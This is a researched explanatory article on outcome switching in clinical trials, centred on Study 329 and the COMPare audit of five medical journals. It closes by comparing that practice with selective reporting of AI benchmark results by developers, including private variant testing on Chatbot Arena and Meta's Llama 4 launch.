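# Outcome switching in clinical trials, the COMPare audit, and selective reporting of AI evaluations

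## What outcome switching is, and the rules meant to prevent it

Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes for a clinical trial from those its investigators fixed in advance, without telling the reader. In 2015 and 2016 the COMPare project, led by the British physician Ben Goldacre, audited five leading medical journals for it. Something similar may happen in artificial intelligence, because developers choose which test results to publish. Some researchers now propose registering AI evaluations before running them.

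A randomised trial compares treatments by assigning patients to them at random. Because chance alone decides who receives a new drug and who receives a placebo (a dummy pill), the groups should start out alike, and a later difference between them is evidence that the drug caused it. To look for such a difference, investigators measure outcomes, such as deaths, blood pressure or the score on a depression scale. A full definition of an outcome states what they measure, how and when. Most trials have many outcomes. Investigators plan to base the main conclusion on the primary outcome, and the others are secondary.

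Investigators record these choices before the first patient joins, in full in the trial's protocol and in brief in a trial registry, a public database that records the date of each entry. They do this because chance affects every measurement, so an investigator who picks the main outcome after seeing the results can pick the one where chance favoured the drug. The investigator may do this without meaning to mislead, because by then that outcome may look like the sensible choice.

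Switching takes five forms. The examples below come from an imaginary trial of a diabetes drug, and in each case the paper does not mention the change.

| Form | Plan before the trial | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Hospital admissions are a secondary outcome | No result for hospital admissions |
| Undeclared addition | Nothing about sleep | Better sleep appears among the results as if planned |
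| Promotion or demotion | Blood glucose is primary, weight secondary | Weight is primary, blood glucose secondary |
| Changed definition | Average change in blood glucose | Share of patients whose glucose fell below a cut-off |
| Changed time point | Blood glucose after one month | Blood glucose after two months |

The last row follows an illustration in *Outcome Discrepancies and Selective Reporting*, a 2015 study of the same five journals that COMPare later audited.

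### Why it misleads

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if one at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the treatment does nothing. A trial of a useless drug therefore has a 5% risk of a false alarm on any single outcome. If the trial measures ten independent outcomes, the chance that none of them produces a false alarm is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result. Some of those false alarms will make the drug look harmful. With the usual two-sided test, the chance of at least one in the drug's favour is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%. A reader who sees only one outcome, presented as the planned one, would have reason to think that chance was 2.5%.

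Real outcomes are rarely independent. Patients who improve on one depression scale, for example, tend to improve on another. If all ten outcomes were perfectly correlated, they would amount to one outcome, and the risk of at least one false positive would be 5%. With ordinary positive correlation, the risk is somewhere between 5% and 40%. The average number of false positives stays at 0.5 per trial (ten times 5%), but correlation concentrates them in fewer trials, which tend to have several each. Four related scales that all favour a drug may therefore reflect a single chance difference between the groups.

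Statisticians can correct for multiple outcomes, most simply by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here would lower it from 5% to 0.5%. But readers can't apply this correction when a paper omits outcomes, because they don't know how many were tested.

Several related practices are easy to confuse with outcome switching. Publication bias concerns whole trials, as when a company runs five and publishes only the two that went well. P-hacking means trying one analysis after another, for instance by leaving out certain patients or handling missing data differently, until a result is statistically significant. It can involve trying one outcome after another, but it can also happen without any change to the planned outcome. HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) means inventing a hypothesis to fit the results and presenting it as the one the trial set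 out to test. It often accompanies the undeclared addition of an outcome, since researchers have to give a reason for having measured it.

Declared changes to a trial's outcomes are different, and often good practice. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to the main reporting guideline for randomised trials, gives the example of a trial whose primary outcome was death from any cause. The monitoring board noticed that fewer patients were dying than expected, so the trial could not have reached an answer at its planned size. The steering committee added a second primary outcome, death or admission to hospital for heart disease, and the paper explained the change. The board had found the problem in a masked analysis, one that did not reveal which patients had received which treatment. This matters because a committee that has not seen which group is doing better cannot pick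 the outcome that makes the drug look best.

### Study 329

The best-known case is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) that SmithKline Beecham, later GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran from 1994 to 1998. It assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or placebo. Martin Keller and colleagues published the results in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" in this age group.

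The protocol's two primary outcomes were the change in Hamilton depression scale score and the proportion of patients who responded, meaning that their score at least halved or ended at 8 or lower. It also named six secondary outcomes. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, obtained the trial data from GSK and reanalysed them as the protocol prescribed. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. Paroxetine's advantage over placebo was therefore 1.6 points, less than the 4 points that the protocol treated as large enough to matter to patients. Neither drug differed significantly from placebo on any prespecified outcome.

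The 2001 paper's significant results all came from four outcomes that appear in no version of the protocol, although the company had amended the protocol on other points. The company's internal report on the trial had compared the groups on 28 variables. The paper listed eight and did not correct for testing so many. With 28 independent variables, a useless drug would have a 76% chance of producing at least one false positive at the 5% threshold. Measures of depression overlap heavily, so the real chance was lower, but it was still above 5%. The protocol also called for an overall test across the three groups, with comparisons between pairs only if that test was significant, but the paper reported only the pairs. Statisticians disagree about whether the overall test is necessary, as Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge.

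GSK defended the four outcomes by saying they came from an analysis plan written about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. That would mean nobody chose them by looking at the results. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for a document from the time to support this, but did not get one. They report that the sponsor changed the secondary outcomes both before and after the unblinding. GSK maintained that the article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors".

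Two of the researchers who reanalysed the trial also had competing interests. Le Noury and colleagues disclose that David Healy was an expert witness for plaintiffs in cases about paroxetine, and that a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyse company documents in a class action over the trial. These interests hardly matter for efficacy, because the team's analyses matched those in the company's internal report. The finding of increased harm, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour, depends more on judgement, because the team recoded the adverse events and the protocol had not specified a coding system. The company had filed some of those events under "emotional lability".

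An outsider reading the paper in 2001 could not have discovered any of this. Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield had to work from internal company documents for *Clinical trials and drug promotion* (2008). Its abstract, published seven years before the reanalysis, describes the trial as negative on all eight protocol outcomes. In 2012, GSK settled civil and criminal charges for $3 billion, including a charge that it had unlawfully promoted paroxetine for teenagers. According to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026), the journal attached its first warning to the 2001 paper, an expression of concern, in 2025. A judge dismissed a suit seeking retraction in March 2026 because the plaintiff lacked standing, and the journal's own review was still open in April.

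### Registries, the editors' rule and CONSORT

Public registration lets outsiders find a trial's plan, which they could not do with Study 329. The United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts that New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, alleging that the company had suppressed and misreported data on paroxetine in children. That September, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its member journals would consider a trial only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling the first participant. The rule took effect in 2005. In 2007, a US law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, widened the duty to register and authorised civil fines for trials that failed to comply.

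Registration went up sharply, but trials were often registered late. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a systematic review by Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), found six studies that had checked registration dates in detail. The median share of trials registered before enrolment was 15%. Researchers who register a trial after the data are in can list whichever outcomes gave favourable results.

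None of these measures requires a paper to match its registry entry. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) addresses this. It is a checklist of what a trial report must contain, first published in 1996 and revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. In the 2010 version, which was in force when COMPare did its audit, item 6a required authors to define the prespecified primary and secondary outcomes completely, including how and when they were assessed. Item 6b required them to report "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons". In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) therefore counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the paper openly declared the switch.

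The 2025 version replaces the older one outright. As Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, set it out, item 14 now spells out what a complete definition includes:

- the variable, such as systolic blood pressure
- the metric, such as the change from the start of the trial or the final value
- the method of aggregation, such as a median or a proportion
- the time point

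Under item 10, authors must report important changes made after the trial began, "including any outcomes or analyses that were not prespecified", and give the reason. Undeclared changes to analyses, which item 6b did not mention, therefore breach the guideline too. Item 26 requires a result for every primary and secondary outcome in each group, and items 21d and 28 require authors to distinguish planned additional analyses from those thought of later. Authors must also give the date of registration and say where to find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan. Item 10 covers "important" changes, whereas item 6b covered "any" change to outcomes, so an author may have some room to argue that a dropped secondary outcome was too minor to mention.

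CONSORT relies entirely on the journals that endorse it for enforcement. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of more than 16,000 trials, which found that endorsing journals reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than other journals did. They caution that this cannot prove endorsement was the cause.

### How common it was before COMPare

An-Wen Chan and colleagues published the first widely cited count in 2004, comparing the protocols of 102 randomised trials with the resulting publications. In 62% of the trials, at least one primary outcome had been changed, added or omitted. In another 48 trials, funded by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, primary outcomes differed in 40%. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that none of the 150 reports mentioned a change, which makes these discrepancies outcome switching.

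Eleven years later, Jones and colleagues reviewed 27 studies that compared papers with registry entries. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. The rate in individual studies ranged from 0% to 100%, but the study that found 100% examined only one trial. Among the trials for which the studies gave details, the most common discrepancy was a new, unregistered primary outcome (13%), followed by omitting a registered one (9%) and changing the timing of one (8%). Nine studies compared trials with and without industry funding. Eight found no significant difference, and the ninth found fewer discrepancies in the industry-funded trials, so Study 329 is a poor guide to which trials switch outcomes.

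The 31% is probably too low for trials that registered on time. Registries keep a history of edits, but most of the 27 studies checked only the current entry. Their median was 26%, compared with 41% for the six studies that checked the outcomes registered before enrolment. Jones and colleagues infer that investigators often edit the registry afterwards to match the paper. The two groups of studies examined different trials, so the gap is only suggestive. The review may also overstate switching, because it counted any difference between registry and paper, and some of those changes may have been declared.

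Eight studies examined whether changes to primary outcomes favoured statistically significant results. Where the direction could be determined, a median of 50% of changes did (interquartile range 28% to 64%). In one study, the direction could not be determined for about half the trials, usually because nobody outside the trial could see the result for the original outcome. Jones and colleagues think the true influence of statistical significance on outcome changes is probably larger than measured. The 50% figure is compatible with both a good deal of deliberate selection and much carelessness, and nobody can tell how much each contributed without the missing results.

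Newer counts show little improvement. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, from 2019, found at least one changed primary outcome in 130 of 389 trials with a clear, timely registration. In 2024, *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* examined 466 malaria publications and found that 124 had primary outcomes entirely inconsistent with the registry. Only four publications gave specific reasons for a discrepancy. Anyone with the registration number can compare a paper's outcomes with the registry, but in 2015, a decade after the editors' rule, Jones and colleagues found that peer reviewers did not routinely consult the registries and that very few journals made checking them a priority.

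## The COMPare audit and the dispute with the journals

Earlier researchers had mostly published overall rates of switching, so readers could not tell which papers to distrust. COMPare named each misreported trial and asked the journal for a correction within weeks of publication. It also kept the replies as evidence of why the problem had lasted so long.

### Method

Goldacre and colleagues examined all 67 randomised trials published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in five journals: the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA), The Lancet, the British Medical Journal (BMJ) and Annals of Internal Medicine.

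For each trial, a researcher looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, or a later version with a log of changes that revealed the original outcomes. If neither was available, the researcher used the last version of the registry entry from before the trial began. A protocol first published after that date did not count, even if it came out long before the results. The researcher then searched the paper and its appendices for each prespecified outcome, even if the wording differed, and noted any outcome that was not in the plan. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior academic repeated the full extraction. Each trial took between one and seven hours to assess.

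The team accepted any change that the authors had declared, without judging whether the reasons were good. If a trial had any undeclared discrepancy, the team sent the journal a letter. The letters followed a template, kept to each journal's word limit and deadline, and listed discrepancies without commenting on motives or on harm to patients. *Raw data* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2016) contains the assessment of every trial and the letter about it, so anyone could check the coding.

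### Results

The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the authors did not declare as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Authors declared only 14% of the outcomes they added.

| Journal | Trials | Protocol from before the trial public | Primary outcomes correct | Secondary outcomes correct | Undeclared additions per trial | Letters published |
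|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | 22 | 19 | 27 of 28 | 190 of 404 | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| JAMA | 13 | 7 | 18 of 22 | 78 of 111 | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 3 | 24 of 34 | 141 of 218 | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| BMJ | 3 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 26 of 36 | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| Annals | 5 | 0 | 4 of 9 | 15 of 49 | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| All | 67 | 29 | 74 of 97 | 450 of 818 | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

In total, 58 trials (87%) needed a letter. That figure covers any discrepancy, so it includes a trial that reported its primary outcome faithfully but dropped one of a dozen secondary outcomes. Problems with primary outcomes were much less common. Goldacre and colleagues found that 13 trials (19.4%) had an unreported primary outcome. This count seems to include some primary outcomes that were demoted rather than omitted, because it includes one NEJM trial although every primary outcome in NEJM appeared somewhere in its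 paper. The median in the review by Jones and colleagues was higher, at 31%, but that review also counted newly introduced primary outcomes.

The number of additions depends heavily on whether each time point counts as a separate outcome, as it did in COMPare. A BMJ trial that measured depression and anxiety at several unplanned time points therefore had 21 additions, apparently most of the 25 that COMPare found in that journal. The trial's authors complained that this exaggerated the scale of switching. The rule is defensible, because CONSORT makes timing part of an outcome's definition, but an average of 5.4 additions does not mean that a typical paper measured five new things.

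Comparisons between journals are also unreliable. The BMJ published only three trials in the six weeks. NEJM trials did best on primary outcomes but reported fewer than half of their secondary ones, perhaps partly because NEJM was the most open journal and published most of its trials' protocols. Protocols tend to list more outcomes than registry entries do, and NEJM trials had about 18 prespecified secondary outcomes each, compared with about nine at JAMA and The Lancet.

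### The letters

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters (40%). The BMJ posted both of its letters online, and Annals posted all five online and printed two of them. The Lancet had no system for quick online comments. It printed 16 of 20 letters, after an average of 150 days and in one case 257, though it gave readers only two weeks to submit a letter about a paper. Goldacre and colleagues had planned to measure the share of letters published in print, which was 18 of 58 (31%).

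JAMA's editors complained that the letters were repetitive and too vague about which outcomes were missing. The team named every missing outcome in its later letters, but JAMA published none of those either and stopped replying.

Only the BMJ's report of REEACT, a trial of computerised therapy for depression, received a formal correction of its outcome reporting. COMPare (2016) presented the journal as an example of best practice, but the BMJ did not correct its other trial report, which had similar problems.

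### The editors' objections

The Annals editors published the fullest criticism, an unsigned 850-word critique, in December 2015. They also posted a comment under four of COMPare's five letters, cautioning readers against relying on COMPare's assessments and saying its points did not merit a response. In *Where does Annals of Internal Medicine stand on outcome switching?*, Goldacre (2016) answered the critique line by line.

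The editors argued that plans can be wrong and someone has to exercise judgement. Investigators may have planned to rely on a biomarker, such as a blood test, when they could report patients' actual health, and a journal that held them to the plan would give readers worse information. Ethics boards, low recruitment and peer reviewers also force changes. Prespecification matters, they wrote, but it is "not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre replied that COMPare did not object to such changes as long as authors disclosed them. The editors said they already asked authors to label unplanned outcomes, but authors had labelled only 6% of the additions in the Annals trials.

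Annals also objected to using registries, whose entries it called "outdated, vague or erroneous". Its editors preferred protocols, which contain more detail. COMPare did too, but none of the five Annals trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. Auditors need old registry entries, even outdated ones, to see what the investigators first planned.

One of the editors' examples is stronger than that reply suggests. The registry entry for a neck pain trial listed pain at 3, 6 and 12 months. The investigators then published a protocol that made 12 months the primary time point, and their paper followed it. COMPare marked this as incorrect because the protocol came out more than a year after the trial began. But the protocol came out two years before the results, so the investigators had less opportunity to choose the time point that suited them. They should still have mentioned the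 change in the paper, as CONSORT required, but the risk of bias was smaller than if they had chosen the time point at the end.

Vague entries cause more difficulty. Another Annals trial had registered "glycaemic control" as a primary outcome. COMPare took this to mean HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past few months. The paper reported HbA1c as a secondary outcome and gave fasting glucose and an index of insulin resistance as primary outcomes. Both primary outcomes were statistically significant, but HbA1c was not. The editors said the investigators had simply defined the term differently. Goldacre thought both alternatives less credible than HbA1c, a clinical judgement that other doctors might dispute. But an entry this vague would let investigators pick whichever measure came out well, and nobody outside the trial could tell whether they had.

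NEJM's main defence was that the discrepancies did not matter. Its editors sent the same reply to four letters, saying they had found no "clinically meaningful discrepancies" serious enough to correct. Annals made a similar argument. COMPare replied that CONSORT makes no exception for harmless switches, and that tolerating them protects people who switch outcomes to mislead. In Retraction Watch's *Top journals give mixed response to learning published trials didn’t proceed*, the team gave the example of an NEJM paper on a kidney cancer trial. The paper reported four of ten prespecified outcomes and disclosed only two of the six omissions. One of the missing outcomes was anxiety and depression at six months, which patients would probably want to know about. The editors did not explain how they had judged each trial, and COMPare had kept clinical importance out of its letters. Nobody established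 how many of the 58 papers reached a conclusion that the planned outcomes would not support.

NEJM and JAMA also said they lacked the space to print every secondary outcome. But the same trial papers each reported several unplanned outcomes, and COMPare accepted results in an online appendix. One team writing in The Lancet said the word limit had kept it from fully describing two of its three primary outcomes, but its paper contained 16 additional outcomes.

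Finally, NEJM argued that a letter added nothing, because any interested reader could compare the paper with the registry and the protocol. This argument was stronger for NEJM than for the other journals, because NEJM had published protocols with most of its trials. But few doctors will spend one to seven hours checking a paper that they assume the journal has already checked. Goldacre made this point in an email to the editors and asked them to reconsider, but they did not reply (Goldacre, 2016, *How did NEJM respond when we tried to correct 20 misreported trials?*).

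That assumption rests partly on CONSORT, whose public list of endorsing journals included all five. NEJM first replied to COMPare that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". JAMA said inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries. The Lancet left its authors to respond, and its editors gave no view of their own when COMPare asked for one. Endorsement therefore committed a journal to very little, and readers had no way of knowing this. Goldacre and colleagues suggested that CONSORT keep separate lists of journals that endorse the guideline and journals that enforce it, or check compliance itself.

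### Trial 22

NEJM did not send COMPare any specific criticism of its coding, but it gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of ASTRAL-1, trial number 22 in the audit. ASTRAL-1 tested twelve weeks of treatment with two antiviral drugs, sofosbuvir and velpatasvir, in patients with hepatitis C. Goldacre and colleagues maintain that the editors were wrong on all six points. The disagreement depends on what counts as the same outcome.

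COMPare correctly marked one planned outcome, SVR4, as missing. SVR4 means sustained virologic response four weeks after treatment ends. The editors said the outcome was in the paper and pointed to a table showing how many patients had no detectable virus at week 4, but the table referred to the fourth week of treatment. A drug can suppress a virus while patients take it, and the infection can return when they stop, so a good result during treatment does not show that the virus stays away.

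COMPare was also right about the average change in the amount of virus since the start of the trial. Calculating it requires the average at follow-up, which the paper did not give. The editors were wrong to say that readers could infer the change from the average at the start and the share of patients who later had no detectable virus.

The editors misread COMPare's coding on two other points. They accused COMPare of overlooking the number of patients who stopped treatment because of side effects. COMPare had marked that outcome as reported and objected only that the paper demoted it from primary to secondary. The editors also defended the reporting of treatment failures, which COMPare had marked as correct.

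The arguments over a fifth complaint are more evenly balanced. The registry entry listed the share of patients with very low virus levels during treatment as a planned outcome, with the time frame "up to 8 weeks". The paper gave results for weeks 2 and 4. COMPare counted the planned outcome as unreported and the two results as new outcomes. Someone could fairly read "up to 8 weeks" as including weeks 2 and 4, but the paper still left out the second half of the period.

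None of this suggests that ASTRAL-1 was hiding bad news. Only 1 of the 624 patients on the drugs stopped taking them because of side effects, so the result for the demoted outcome was very good. NEJM had some grounds for calling the discrepancies minor, but its editors got the facts of the paper wrong while defending it.

### What the trialists said

In a companion study, Goldacre and colleagues analysed the trial investigators' published replies. Twenty teams answered the 23 published letters. Eight teams acknowledged a specific discrepancy, but six of those added caveats or made further mistakes about the rules. Three teams said their error was failing to update the registry, but changing the registered plan to match the paper would have hidden the switch.

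Many replies assumed a different deadline for fixing a trial's plan. The investigators in PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for resistant hypertension, said they had listed all their outcomes before anyone unblinded the data. If so, they could not have chosen outcomes by comparing the treatment groups. COMPare applied CONSORT's stricter deadline, the start of the trial, so it counted some changes that carried little risk of bias. Another team complained more broadly that COMPare was also catching researchers who "have simply made minor errors of omission in their registry entries".

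Other replies were harder to defend. One team said its paper had made clear that pneumonia diagnosed by a physician was not a primary outcome, but the paper called it the "co-primary outcome". Some teams asked readers to trust them, or described how hard trials are to run. One team wrote that COMPare had placed itself "outside the research community". A BMJ team first wrote that it didn't think its deviation was "a hanging offence", but accepted a few weeks later that "by rule, we have failed to be entirely transparent".

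Goldacre and colleagues could not tell whether the mistaken statements came from ignorance or from a wish to protect a reputation, so they called them "inaccurate". They also suggested a mixture of the two, in which researchers do not understand the rules well and have little reason to learn them, because a journal will probably print one reply and not pursue the matter.

### How reliable the audit was

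COMPare covered trials published in five elite journals over six weeks, so its rates may not hold elsewhere. Its letters were also part of a coordinated campaign, and editors may treat such letters differently from one sent by a single reader.

The COMPare team knows of two coding errors among 756 discrepancies, or 0.26%. In both cases it had marked an outcome as missing when the trialists had reported it in different words. The true error rate is probably higher, because the 0.26% counts only mistakes that somebody pointed out and the team accepted. Trialists had little reason to complain about discrepancies that the team had missed. NEJM and JAMA also printed none of COMPare's letters, so trialists who published there had no published criticism to answer.

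A larger weakness is that COMPare judged its own dispute. The same people coded the trials, argued with the editors, decided that the editors' corrections were wrong and sorted the trialists' replies into categories such as "diversion". They disclosed that two of them had worked with the BMJ, the journal they praised most, on an earlier transparency campaign. Publishing the coding sheets partly makes up for this, because outsiders can settle a question like the meaning of SVR4 without trusting either side. Outsiders would find it much harder to check the labels COMPare gave to people's motives and rhetoric.

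### What followed

The clearest change came at Annals. In March 2016 the team asked for the protocol of an Annals trial whose paper listed it as available on request. Gilead Sciences, a drug company, replied that it was confidential. Annals later corrected the statement and announced that it would publish a dated protocol, with any amendments, alongside every trial submitted after 19 April. Retraction Watch's *In major shift, medical journal to publish protocols along with clinical trials* (2016) quotes Darren Taichman, the journal's executive deputy editor, as saying that Annals had planned the change before COMPare but acted sooner because of the withheld protocol.

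Nobody knows whether reporting in the five journals improved. In a 2019 paper, Goldacre and colleagues wrote that they were reassessing the same journals, but they do not appear to have published any results. The project's website lists only the two papers from 2019.

Studies of other trials give little sign of general improvement. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 89 articles and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% in a secondary one. Later articles did not find lower rates than earlier ones. Many of the articles did not report whether authors had declared the changes, so these figures overstate switching to some extent. Of the research teams whose articles were pooled, only COMPare's had tried to correct the papers it examined.

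In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (2023), Holst, Haslberger and colleagues followed 292 German trials through every version of their registry entries. A primary outcome changed in 55% of them, though many changes were small, such as a new detail about how to measure the outcome. Only 2 of the 161 papers from trials with a change mentioned it. In 14% of trials, the paper matched the latest registry entry, and the change was visible only in older versions. The trials in the study finished between 2009 and 2017, mostly too early for COMPare to have influenced them.

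Later trials, conducted during the pandemic, did no better. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* compared 212 papers with their registry entries and found different primary outcomes in 104, of which 16 gave a reason. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a lower rate, with major discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials published in gastroenterology and liver journals.

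Estimates vary this much partly because researchers count different things. In *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026) describe a 2024 study of stroke trials that found selective reporting in 72 of 82, and a review that judged 110 of 123 trials free of bias in their primary outcomes. The reviewers started with 600 trials but found a protocol or registry entry for only those 123, which may well have been more carefully run than the rest.

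Some researchers have since tried to catch switching before publication. In one trial, researchers sent peer reviewers the registry information for the paper they were reviewing, but it made no difference. *Discrepancy review* (2022) tested a more direct approach, in which journals assigned a reviewer solely to compare the manuscript with its registration. Across 21 manuscripts, the authors dealt with most of the points the reviewers raised. This was a feasibility study, too small to show whether published papers improve. But a simplified version of the check took a median of 28 minutes for a clinical trial, far less than COMPare needed, partly because a reviewer who suspects a discrepancy can ask the authors about it instead of having to prove it.

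## Selective reporting in AI evaluations, and how far it resembles outcome switching

AI developers usually announce a new model with its scores on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The comparison with outcome switching assumes that developers publish a plan, obtain many results, choose which to report after seeing them, and do not tell readers, so that outsiders can check the choice against the plan. There is good evidence that developers obtain many results, and some evidence that they choose after seeing them and tell readers too little. But they rarely publish a plan, so most AI cases are selective reporting and not outcome switching in the strict sense.

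### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organisers, LMArena (now called Arena), turn the votes into a score for each model and publish a ranking. The scores work like chess ratings, so a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

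Developers can also test unreleased models on the site under anonymous labels. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 of the site's head-to-head contests between January and March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their makers. They attributed 27 to Meta, all from the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten to Google. They found another 16 Meta variants on the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks. LMArena published scores only for publicly available models, so a developer could test many variants, release the one that did best and leave the other scores unpublished.

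Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could not show that Meta had picked its highest scorer. But they explained why a company might do so. At the end of development, a company usually has several candidate models of similar overall quality, each better at different tasks, and a clear lead on a popular leaderboard can settle the choice.

Several of the researchers, including the first author, had a stake in the results because they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. LMArena also had a stake, since it was defending its own product. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's figures, but not the count of 27.

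### How much the choice inflates a score

Suppose a developer submits ten identical variants of a model, each with a true score of 1,200. The site measures each one from a limited number of votes, with a standard error of 10 points, so about two-thirds of the measured scores fall within 10 points of the truth. A single variant's score would be correct on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1,215, because the largest of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean. A developer that publishes only the highest score therefore overstates the model's true score by about 15 points on average.

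The excess grows slowly with the number of variants, reaching about 20 points with 27 variants and 22 points with 50. It is also proportional to the standard error, so four times as many votes would halve it.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from the noise. The intervals extended about 21 points either side of each score. If they were the usual 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, close to the one in the example above.

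The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Nine other models scored between them. Each experiment used only one pair, so neither shows how large the gap typically is.

The paper's simulation is less convincing. Its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that the original chart was unrelated to real votes and that the size of the gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena ran its own simulation, starting from real Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The arithmetic above gives the same result if the standard error is about 5 points. Even 11 points could move a model above a few others where scores are close, as they were around the two Aya copies.

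Part of the disagreement is about what should count as inflation. Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differed in true skill, so some of the gain came from finding a better model. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that this part of the gain is not a problem because benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if the public gets the variant that earned the score. Drug companies also screen many compounds and develop the most promising one, but they then test it in a new trial because luck probably contributed to the result that got it selected.

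Fresh votes on the leaderboard can serve the same purpose as the new trial. The excess in the example would fall from 15 points to about 8 if the site added an equal number of fresh votes to the old ones, and it would disappear if the site counted only the fresh votes.

LMArena promised in its reply that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The April 2026 version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, applies a similar label to any model tested anonymously before release, however few variants the developer tried. But developers still receive the scores of unreleased variants privately and can withdraw a variant during testing. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer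 could test at once. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does neither, though it bars anyone from stopping the test of a model that is already public.

### What readers are told

LMArena denies that private testing was secret. It says that it has had a public policy on unreleased models since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for. Singh and colleagues call the practice undisclosed and believe that only some companies knew about it, because they found no private models from academic laboratories. Even someone who had read the policy could not tell whether a particular score was the only one a developer had obtained or the best of 27. Readers need to know how many variants were tested to correct for the selection, just as they need to know how many outcomes a trial measured.

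A company can disclose a choice and still mislead, as Meta did with Llama 4. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised the performance of one of the new models, Maverick, relative to its cost, and in the same sentence gave a leaderboard score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". That score put Maverick in second place. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), the public could not use this version, which Meta's fine print described as "optimized for conversationality".

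LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the public version to the site. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that this version ranked 32nd a week after the launch. The Decoder cautioned that score differences were often marginal, so a fall of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*) and that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results" (Slashdot, *'Results Were Fudged'*). This is the most direct evidence that Meta chose its results for how they looked. But LeCun has said that he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models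 after the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him.

Meta had denied in April 2025 that it trained its models on test sets, which would have let them learn the answers in advance. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, called such claims "simply not true". LeCun described a different practice, entering whichever version of a model suited each test, so both men could be right.

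Meta's use of the experimental version also differs from outcome switching because Meta changed the model being tested rather than the measure. A drug company would be doing something similar if it tested one formulation for pain relief and another for side effects, then published both results under one brand name.

### The missing plan

COMPare could check papers against registries and protocols, but researchers who study AI announcements usually have only the announcements. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned in 139 model releases from 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer and 89 appeared with only one model. Even the most popular, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

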